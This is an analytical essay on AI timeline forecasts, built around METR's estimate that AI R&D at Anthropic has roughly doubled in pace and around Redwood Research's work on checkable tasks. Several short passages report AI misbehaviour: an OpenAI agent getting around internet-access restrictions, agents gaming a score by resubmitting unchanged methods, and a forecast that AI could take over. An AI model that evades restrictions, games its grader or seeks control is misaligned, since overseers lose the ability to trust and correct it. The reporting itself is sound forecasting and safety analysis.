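The April revision doesn't refute the argument about RL, since Kokotajlo had allowed until the end of 2027 for a slowdown and RL compute may still have been catching up. But it made the forecasts more vulnerable to a slowdown, because the model has no RL term and a shorter doubling time therefore extrapolates the pace of the RL era.

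METR may also be unable to show the slowdown if it comes. Most of the tasks behind its original measurements took human contractors eight hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the expanded set as nearly saturated. To measure stronger models, METR has to design much longer tasks and pay people to complete them. In December, Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less given up by 2027, and that nobody could tell whether horizons were rising steadily or accelerating.

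### Measuring the speedup instead

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two other ways to estimate when an AC would arrive. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters have to guess what revenue an AC would bring in, and revenue also depends on profit margins and how much compute a company sets aside for customers.

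They gave more weight to coding uplift. In the simplest form of the method, uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate, which is the assumption the 2025 code was supposed to contain. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2x, that uplift minus 1 doubled every 5 months, and that an automated coder would correspond to 20x. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

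| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Date of AC |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift is 1.2x today | May 2029 |
| Uplift is 4x today | September 2027 |
| AC corresponds to 32x | September 2028 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling takes 10 months | Early 2030 |

The inputs are weak. The 4x comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's employees, and the 1.2x is the upper figure from a METR study that METR considers biased downward. Anthropic's employees had reported 1.25x seven months earlier, which implies that the gain above 1x doubled about every two months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lengthens this to about 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model was above the company's long-term trend. Employees may well overstate how much AI helps them, but the doubling time is still correct if they always overstate the gain by the same factor.

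An uplift forecast depends less on what happens to RL than a time-horizon forecast does, partly because there is less left to extrapolate. An 80% horizon of one hour has to double 11 times to reach one working year, so a change from four-month to eight-month doublings would add 44 months. If uplift took twice as long to reach its end point, that would add only 21 months, because it has just over four doublings to go. The end point is also clearer for uplift. Kokotajlo had wondered whether an AC needed a horizon of one month or 100 years, which are ten doublings apart, while 20x and 32x uplift are less than one doubling apart. Superexponential growth also matters less for uplift, because there are fewer doublings left and the end point is clearer.

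Uplift also reflects some of the effects of poor transfer. If RL makes models excellent at checkable puzzles but little better at an engineer's daily work, time horizons on cleanly scored tasks will still rise, but uplift will rise only as much as the engineer's output does. A forecast that starts from uplift therefore doesn't need a separate estimate of how well coding skill transfers from training tasks to the job. However, uplift does not measure whether that skill transfers to research taste, which matters for a SAR.

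All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates for an AC, which made him somewhat more confident. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, although Lifland looked at the simple uplift model first. The agreement is still weak evidence against a coming slowdown, because time horizon, uplift and revenue all grew while laboratories were scaling up RL. If that growth was temporary, all three methods would give dates that are too early.

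The final forecasts are for a world where AI advances as fast as technically feasible, and they remain very wide. Lifland's 80% interval for an automated coder runs from June 2027 to October 2070, and Kokotajlo's from January 2027 to April 2030.

As the automated coder (AC) gets closer, a slowdown in RL has less time to delay it. In December 2025, Kokotajlo expected the slowdown to come about four years before an AC. Under his August estimates, uplift would reach about 6x by August 2027. If the pace of progress halved then, each doubling would take ten months instead of five. The remaining doublings would take 18 months instead of 9, and the simple model would give an AC in early 2029 rather than May 2028.

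## METR's estimate of AI-driven acceleration and the forecasts revised after it

In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder (AC) was November 2027, and he gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029. On November 10, he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project all predicted that a SAR, the later of the two milestones, would probably arrive in 2027. Their main reason was a November 5 report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for most of the speedup.

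### METR's access to Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data, from August 12 to October 29. Outsiders usually have to judge a laboratory's progress from the models it releases. The METR team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

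In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, TheZvi quotes METR's list of the data it saw. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute in many domains, the history of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and RL, staff numbers, and documents on research that AI had done autonomously. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models themselves.

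In exchange, Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on the removed material, which they did. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup could help other companies go faster. Forecasters need that information to judge how long the speedup will last, so they have to rely on METR's judgment for the part that matters most to them. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

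### The evidence for a doubled pace

METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence of acceleration is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The result depends on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

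Including other developers' models lowers the estimate from 1.9x to 1.4x. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Whether 1.9x is a good measure of Anthropic's progress depends on which explanation is right, but neither would make it a good estimate for the whole industry.

METR's estimate also depends heavily on a few recent unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test. Anthropic had reported a 1.7x acceleration in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, which finished training between July and October. TheZvi notes that someone looking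 only at released models could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed. The unreleased models help explain why the public Epoch Capabilities Index rose at a steady 14 to 16 points a year while the AECI accelerated.

The comparison period matters too, because developers were already scaling up RL during it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each predicted held-out data. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. METR's twofold speedup would therefore come on top of the industry's RL-era pace. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model only in early 2025, more than halfway through METR's comparison period, so some of its gains from scaling RL may have come later than other companies'.

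METR acknowledges a related problem in the opening of its report, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German. Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. The AECI also concentrates on tasks with checkable answers. But AECI growth has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and some of the growth rates METR examined had recently risen again.

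### How twice the pace becomes 1.7x

METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. This agrees with a calculation in which the effects of different causes multiply:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 and 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15

AI alone would then make progress 1.74 times as fast and everything else would make it 1.15 times as fast, which multiply to 2x. If the contributions were added instead, AI would account for 80% of the extra pace, or 1.8x on its own. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in METR's two estimates.

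| Total pace | AI's share of the speedup | AI-driven pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 80% | 1.2x |
| 2x | 50% | 1.4x |
| 2x | 80% | 1.7x |
| 3x | 80% | 2.4x |

Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up overall progress by 1.7x is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Part of progress comes from growth in training compute, which METR is confident did not speed up. If better software supplies half of all progress, as Jurkovic assumed for 2024, software has to improve 2.4 times as fast to bring the total to 1.7x. In METR's earlier formula for research output, this takes about 12 times the research labor if labor's exponent is 0.35, the top of METR's range, and about 1,500 times if it is 0.12, the bottom.

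Anthropic employees gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls. Those using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the figure staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and individual gains do not add up to an equal gain for the company. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing.

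The match with 12x therefore shows only that the estimates are compatible. If AI is making progress 1.7x as fast, either it has multiplied research labor roughly tenfold or labor matters more to research than METR's formula assumed. If scarce compute limits research as much as the lower exponent implies, which is closer to Ege Erdil's view, METR's estimate of AI's contribution is probably too high.

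METR's Thomas Kwa had estimated AI's effect on research labor from the amount of code Anthropic's contributors merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argued that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. For example, if output grows with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code gives twice the output. Some of his colleagues disagreed. Even if he was right, twice the labor would make software progress about 1.3 times as fast at the top of METR's range, and overall progress about 1.14 times as fast. AI's contribution would have had to grow a great deal between spring and October to reach 1.7x.

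### How the forecasters date a SAR

In *AI 2027*, AI does not speed up progress by 1.7x until about spring 2027, so Lifland and colleagues describe the real acceleration as five months ahead of the scenario. They had not expected this. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by at least 1.7x by November 2026.

They used several methods to estimate what the new pace implied for a SAR.

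| Method | Date of SAR | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in research taste | July or September 2027 | The recent pace continues |
| Extend staff reports of labor uplift | Mid-2028 | Uplift grows exponentially |
| Extend Anthropic's levels of automation | Late 2027 | The company's ratings are accurate |
| Extend the growth in uplift per capability point | July or December 2027 | Each point adds more uplift than the last |
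| Tom Davidson's simple model | During 2027 | Software can keep accelerating without more compute |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model with a 1.7x pace | February 2027 | METR's estimate is right |

The taste method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. Because Anthropic's models have recently improved faster, their modeled taste reaches the level of the best human researchers sooner. The method gives July 2027, or September if it allows for uncertainty in the parameters. It does not assume that progress will accelerate further.

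This forecast is therefore fairly resistant to a slowdown. If the pace fell back to its historical rate at the start of 2027, the July date would move only to about January 2028, and the September date to spring 2028. Falling returns to RL would cause a long delay only if they came very soon or slowed progress to well below its old rate. But the method also assumes, as the model does, that other gains carry over to taste. If most of Anthropic's recent improvement was on checkable tasks and did not transfer, both the starting point and the pace are wrong.

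In the method based on uplift per capability point, Lifland and colleagues infer that each additional point on the capability index has recently been multiplying uplift by a growing factor, and they extrapolate that growth. If staff reports of past uplift are accurate, the method gives December 2027. If AI provided no meaningful help a year ago, it gives an earlier date, July, because the whole effect must then have appeared in twelve months.

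For the last row of the table, the forecasters selected the simulations that matched METR's estimate. The median SAR date in these simulations is February 2027. In the median case, AI has the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. When the forecasters also required an AI-driven pace of 1.2x in May 2026, the dates became later, because most of the selected simulations had accelerated more steeply.

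Selecting runs this way makes sense if METR's estimate is accurate. If the estimate is noisy, its disagreement with the model is also a reason to doubt the estimate. Someone who started with a 4% chance of a 1.7x pace would need evidence 24 times as likely with that pace as without it to reach even odds. The forecasters had good reasons not to fully trust the 4%, since it came from one model whose limits they knew. But they then used the same model to forecast a SAR, and their attempt to explain why it had been wrong was preliminary and reached no strong conclusions.

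The methods also share much of their evidence. The taste method and the filtered model both use METR's estimate, and the labor method and one version of the capability-points method both use staff reports. Davidson's model assumes a condition that held in only 38% of runs in the project's earlier simulations. The similar dates are therefore less reassuring than six independent estimates would be.

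These methods, like the project's earlier forecasts, do not use RL compute or the returns to it as inputs. The authors' overall forecasts are close to the middle of the table, with a SAR likely in 2027. The authors put the chance of an AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

### Anthropic's measures of its own automation

The automation data in the table come from an index that Anthropic published in September 2026. It gives the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning Claude does the work under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which could inflate the share if they overrate Claude's contribution.

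The index measures who does the work, so it has to be converted into a speed to be compared with METR's estimate. If the 26% took people no time and nothing else changed, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. Supervision takes time, so the real gain from this part is smaller, but AI also helps people with the other 74%. Employees told METR that research was speeding up mainly through this kind of help, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

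Two measurements are too few to show how the share will grow. A straight line from 1% in February through 26% in August passes 50% around February 2027 and reaches 100% in early 2028. An S-curve through the same two points passes 95% as early as March 2027. Benjamin Todd, whose extrapolation TheZvi quotes, expected Claude to lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and thought nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year. Anthropic has presumably automated the easiest work first, so the last few percent may take much longer than these curves imply.

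Anthropic had also estimated AI's effect on its pace of research, and said in its public risk report in August that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2x. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97x from one of the private report's leading indicators.

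METR therefore thought that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In September, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5x or more. All these numbers fall within METR's wide range. Whether the speedup is just under or just over 2x may matter for a company's safety commitments, but it makes little difference to a forecast.

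### Separating AI labor from reinforcement learning

A faster pace does not by itself show whether AI labor or RL caused it. Suppose two companies each used to gain 15 points a year on some index, 5 from growth in RL compute and 10 from everything else, and both now gain 30. The first used AI labor to speed up its other research, while the second scaled up RL faster. If a compute slowdown then cuts the contribution of RL compute to a fifth, as in Josh You's calculation, the second company's progress slows more.

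| Invented case | Points from RL compute | Points from everything else | Yearly gain now | After a compute slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labor caused the speedup | 5 | 25 | 30 | 26 |
| RL scaling caused the speedup | 20 | 10 | 30 | 14 |

METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster, which is evidence against RL scaling as the cause. This evidence is not conclusive, because RL compute can grow quickly from a small base without raising the total much. METR saw compute figures for separate domains, so it may have ruled this out, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking.

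The timing suggests that RL may have contributed at first. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role when progress sped up in late 2025. If the total pace was 2x in May 2026 and AI accounted for 1.2x, other causes must have supplied about 1.7x. For October, METR's estimates imply that they supplied only 1.15x. One explanation is that a temporary boost, perhaps from RL, faded just as AI began to contribute more. If the boost did come from RL, its returns flattened while automation increased, and the gains from automation hid the loss. Another explanation is that the total pace was well below 2x in May and has since risen above the average for the year. The public figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

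AI labor can also produce its gains through RL. For example, Claude might write thousands of new training tasks, fix their graders and help run the training. METR would reasonably attribute the resulting improvement to AI, but that improvement would still shrink if returns to RL fell. An estimate that AI causes 80% of the acceleration therefore does not mean that 80% of the acceleration would remain if returns to RL fell.

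METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, and it observed no strong diminishing returns. If this is right, Anthropic could reach a SAR on the AI Futures Project's schedule before flattening returns stop it. But METR is not confident in the finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic provided more information. A lack of bottlenecks on the well-specified tasks that the AECI measures is also weak evidence about research taste. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

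### Disagreement about 2027

Before the assessment, METR had a general reason to doubt that Anthropic's overall progress would clearly accelerate. Progress depends on growing compute and has diminishing returns, so other inputs would have to increase enormously to double its pace. Most of the staff who worked on the assessment came to think the pace had probably doubled, though some disagreement remained. According to TheZvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

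Todd had also been doubtful earlier in the year, arguing in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. He thought the clearest sign of a large acceleration would be an upward bend in benchmark results. METR has since reported such a bend at Anthropic, but the 1.4x estimate for all developers is much weaker evidence of acceleration across the industry.

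TheZvi accepts that progress is accelerating but disagrees with the AI Futures Project about the date. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Unless companies act to slow down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028. He warns that past observations are noisy and that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move the date a lot.

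A simple calculation supports the warning. Suppose AI speeds up progress, and the speedup above the historical rate of 1x doubles at regular intervals. If the pace rose from 1.2x in May 2026 to 1.7x in November, the speedup doubled about every 3.3 months, and the pace will reach 10x by about November 2027. If the pace in May was already 1.4x, the doubling time is 7.4 months, and the pace will reach 10x in early 2029. An error of 0.2 in the May figure, which nobody measured precisely, would therefore push the forecast back by more than a year.

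Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, is more worried about the near future. According to TheZvi, Christiano thinks progress is on course to become very rapid very soon, and that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. He wants developers to pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. His forecast is about loss of human control, so it can't be compared directly with a date for a SAR. An AI that can replace all of a company's researchers could make further progress very fast, but it would not necessarily take over.

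### Slowdowns by choice

The project's 2027 date assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but developers slowed some of their work in 2026. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that it had paused deployment-focused RL training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned frontier RL run until August 28. In late September, OpenAI paused other training in which its most capable models used tools, after an agent got around restrictions on internet access. Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks over the summer.

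These pauses were responses to safety problems and do not show that returns to RL had fallen. A long enough pause would still look like a slowdown in capability data, and an outsider could easily mistake it for flattening returns. Unlike flattening returns, though, a pause should leave the next tenfold increase in RL compute improving capabilities about as much as it would have before, and perhaps more if the company's researchers found better methods during it.

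In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI capabilities more slowly. Lifland and colleagues go further and favor an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If companies adopted either proposal, progress could slow before a SAR arrived, even if METR is right that there is no technical bottleneck.

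## Redwood Research on transfer from easily checked software tasks

METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic on well-specified tasks, but research also includes work that no program can score. In spring 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that the gap between AI's ability on easily checked work and its ability on other work was about five times as large as he had thought. He therefore moved his forecast for automated AI research earlier, even though most AI research is not the kind of task on which AI had surprised him.

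### Horizons on tasks that are easy to check

Greenblatt calls his category ESNI, for easy-and-cheap-to-verify software engineering tasks (ES) that need little or no new ideation (NI). An idea counts as new if it is not already on the internet. Examples include writing a faster replacement for an existing program and building an internal tool from a precise specification. A task can take years, as long as tests quickly show what is still wrong.

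He estimated that the 50% time horizon on ESNI tasks was around 20 times the horizon on METR's suite, up from the roughly 4 times he had expected. For randomly chosen engineering tasks inside AI companies, he thought the horizon was two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and that this gap was not growing rapidly. The table applies his ratios to a hypothetical model with a ten-hour horizon on METR's tasks.

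| Tasks | Compared with METR's suite | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| ESNI, as Greenblatt had expected | 4x | 1 working week |
| ESNI, his 2026 estimate | 20x | 5 working weeks |
| ESNI, a value he found plausible | Over 100x | Over half a working year |
| Random tasks inside AI companies | 1/3 to 1/2 | 3 to 5 hours |

Greenblatt estimated these figures from a few demonstrations rather than measuring them on a sample of tasks. He gave AI agents two software projects that he thought would take a person 3 to 30 years. With a program he had written to coordinate them and one or two hours' worth of written guidance, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One result matched or nearly beat a commercial program in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked features. He also drew on a C compiler that Claude had written almost entirely by itself, and on results that METR and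 Epoch AI had not yet published. From this evidence, he estimated that the ESNI horizon on March 1 was between a month and several years, on a budget similar to the cost of human labor. For the model in the table, a month is 17 times the METR horizon and three years is 600 times, so his figure of 20 is near the bottom of his range.

It is also uncertain how much work the demonstrations represent. In the discussion of Redwood Research's post on the forum LessWrong, a critic objected that the compiler left out the hard parts and produced extremely slow programs. Greenblatt replied that Anthropic had been open about these limits and that the compiler still represented roughly a year of work. The critic conceded only that it represented a month or more.

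### Why tests make such a difference

In Greenblatt's explanation, easy checking helps in two ways. Developers can use the checks to train the model with RL. The model can also write its own tests while it works and keep fixing whatever fails, so a bad early decision does little harm if the model gets enough attempts.

He thinks performance drops a lot when an AI can't test its own work, even if its developer can still score the results in training, and that the further drop is much smaller when the developer can't score them either. If so, RL is not the main reason for the long horizons, because RL needs only the developer's score. More RL environments, which Mechanize recommends, would then bring smaller gains on work that the model can't test. The two effects are hard to separate, though, since RL may have taught models to use tests so well.

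Another commenter on the post thought that ESNI tasks were also unusually easy to divide up. If a project has a full set of tests and a working original to copy, a newcomer can pick one failing test, see how the original behaves and fix the problem. A large team of newcomers could finish the project even if each stayed only a few days. The commenter suggested measuring the horizon by how long each person has to stay, which might give a few days or a week for projects that would take one person months. Greenblatt broadly agreed. He added that a one-week horizon of this kind could speed up AI research far more than a one-week horizon on METR's definition, because a company can put many agents on one job. But if the long horizons come from dividing up the work, further RL may not produce similar horizons on research that one person has to understand as a whole.

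Greenblatt expected the 50% horizon on ESNI tasks to reach years or decades by the end of 2026, while the 90% horizon would still be hours or days. A third commenter pointed out how odd this is. If a task is a long series of similar steps, each with the same small chance of failure, the ratio between the two horizons is fixed:

ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6

One working year is more than 80 times as long as three working days. The commenter attributed this gap to tasks that contain a trap, a point where the AI needs taste or an idea of its own, and Greenblatt agreed that some tasks do. Judgment therefore seems to limit AI even in the category of tasks he defined to exclude it.

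### How much of AI research is easy to check

Greenblatt thinks that little of today's AI research is straightforwardly ESNI.

| Work at an AI company | Cheap to check? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a fast version of a precisely specified experiment | Yes | A slow version that is known to be correct gives the right answers |
| Improving prompts against a good benchmark | Yes | Each test costs little |
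| Speeding up a full-scale training run | No | Each test is itself an expensive run |
| Building RL environments | Unclear | Flaws are hard to spot, and their cost is unknown |
| Choosing experiments and interpreting results | No | This takes taste |

Agents can also struggle with tasks that are easy to check. Greenblatt gave his agents an AI research task of this kind that involved improving something already well optimized. They made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, compared with months' on the software projects. They were poor at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue, and they spent most of their time on small adjustments.

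If laboratories can recast most of their research as checkable tasks, RL gains would lead directly to automated research. They might, for example, replace large experiments with small ones that predict the same result, or build a grader that reliably identifies good research plans. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) could then follow soon after an Automated Coder (AC), and returns to RL would need to continue only until then. If judgment and the choice of experiments are hard to check, RL can saturate on coding without automating research. Models would go from solving most checkable tasks to solving nearly all of them, but people would still have to decide what to try.

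Greenblatt expects something between these cases. He believes much current progress comes from fairly unexciting research, so AIs that are very fast engineers with mediocre taste could speed up progress a lot. People would still supply ideas and some of the taste, but AI might run large parts of a project for months. It seemed to him that AI was at least several years away from matching the taste of the best human researchers, which he equates with using expensive experiments as efficiently as they do.

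Greenblatt found AI's taste poor in many domains and thought it was improving much more slowly than general skill at acting as an agent. One explanation he gives is that taste transfers poorly between domains, so outside the areas where a model has had heavy RL, it improves mainly through pretraining. He estimated that pretraining progress was two or three times slower than AI progress overall. If this explanation is right, falling returns to RL on code would barely slow improvement in taste, because RL on code was contributing little to it. In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, taste improves with effective compute, whatever its source. Greenblatt expected unusually fast pretraining progress in 2026, which OpenAI has since reported, so taste may be improving faster than when he wrote.

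### Agents with an open research question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the kind of work that Greenblatt thought AI did badly. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and gave each question to an AI agent. The researchers who had written each paper then graded the agent's result as if they were reviewing it for a conference. The agent could not look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same problems. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives inputs unlike those it was given before.

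Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented chips and full access to the web. The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to hit technical errors they could not resolve. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

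The agents began with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the authors' own early ideas, but abandoned them after weak tests on small sets of synthetic or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other tried several detectors without success and argued that no such detector could exist, which its grader, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap". Neither agent started again with a new approach, and both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

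AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults. The agents' own review step never accepted a draft, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues raise the possibility that a reliable AI reviewer could make research checkable by providing the score that RL needs. They can't tell whether the reviewer recognizes good research, though, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

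Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they disclose. A software bug made one agent lose its accumulated context 14 times, but the other agent lost its context only 5 times and failed in much the same way. When the team gave the second question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding tool, the model repeated most of the failures and used up its $3,000 in just over two days. The evidence that mid-2026 agents lacked judgment is fairly good for questions like these but weaker for AI research as a whole, because Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of a laboratory's progress depends on open-ended questions rather than on raising a known score.

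### The same model with a score to raise

Opus 4.8 did much better when it had a score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used Opus 4.8 to build automated researchers that train small models out of ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again.

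For each of three to five benchmarks, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% closes half of the gap to 100%. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares across the benchmarks. That mean is zero if any share is zero, so agents got no credit for improving scores on some benchmarks if they made no progress on another.

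The leading method for each of the ten problems also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight researchers experienced in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

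A second comparison is better evidence about taste. Thirty runs that started from a human researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agent chose its own direction. A good starting idea apparently helped little when the agents could get a score quickly. The agents also needed few new ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one published approach. People had already done much of the work that takes judgment by choosing the benchmarks and checking that these measured the right behavior.

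It also mattered that each training run was short. At 30 minutes each, 150 runs take 75 hours of chip time, compared with 7,200 hours if each run took two days. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only when an AI works for days.

In an early test on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviors, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This kind of scored research can evidently work on frontier models, but the audit covers only behaviors that people already know how to test.

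The contrast between the two studies fits Greenblatt's account, but they differed in more than the score. Beating ideas that people could not revise is easier than getting a paper accepted at NeurIPS, and one agent could try dozens of methods in the time the other spent on a single paper. Neither study isolates the effect of RL. Cheng and colleagues found uneven transfer in their RL experiments, so success on checkable tasks is a poor basis for predicting gains in research judgment.

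Turning research into scored tasks also works only if the scores are accurate. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research are hard to supervise, so automated work could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor AI notice. RL with a grader that misses the same errors would reward them. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. That rate is low, but their monitors were checking against known rules, while a grader of open-ended research would have to recognize mistakes that nobody had listed in advance.

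### Greenblatt's dates for automated research

Greenblatt became less confident in early automation during 2025, according to Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). His spring 2026 update more than reversed that change for the near term. He also began to forecast a weaker milestone, parity, at which the leading company would be better off losing all its human researchers and programmers than going back to the AI of 2020.

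| Time of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | Full automation of AI research | 25% by the start of 2029, 50% by the start of 2033 |
| Later in 2025 | Full automation of AI research | 15% by the start of 2029, 45% by the start of 2033 |
| Spring 2026 | Full automation of AI research | About 26% by the end of 2028 |
| Spring 2026 | Parity in AI research | 30% by the end of 2028, median early 2031 |

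He changed his view of RL less than his forecast dates. He had expected slower progress in 2026 than in 2025, partly because he thought 2025 had benefited from easy gains in RL. In spring 2026 he still gave this some weight, but he now expected faster progress, helped by larger training runs (probably mostly pretraining), better programs for coordinating agents, and AI's own contribution to research. He also expected growth in compute to start slowing within about three years, as chip production or investment reached its limits. That would be around early 2029, two years before his median date for parity. In his median case, automation still arrives, but after growth in compute slows. Automation comes first in most of the 30% of cases where parity arrives by the end of 2028.

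Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from November 2025, suggests why ESNI tasks moved his dates only this far. In it, he sketched what would have to happen for Anthropic's prediction to come true, which he thought about 6% likely. In that timeline, AI could rebuild something like the compiler for the Rust programming language only a month or two before it fully automated research engineering. By the following spring, AI was finishing similar but less demanding large projects, yet he still estimated that an AC was about four years away. Large checkable projects therefore seem to be a weaker sign of imminent automation than his sketch implied.

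Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written in April, gave the four-year figure and a median of five years for parity. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its employees do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. If convinced that it was, he would tentatively cut his medians to 1.3 years for an AC and 2.5 for parity. He estimated that such a speedup would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast.

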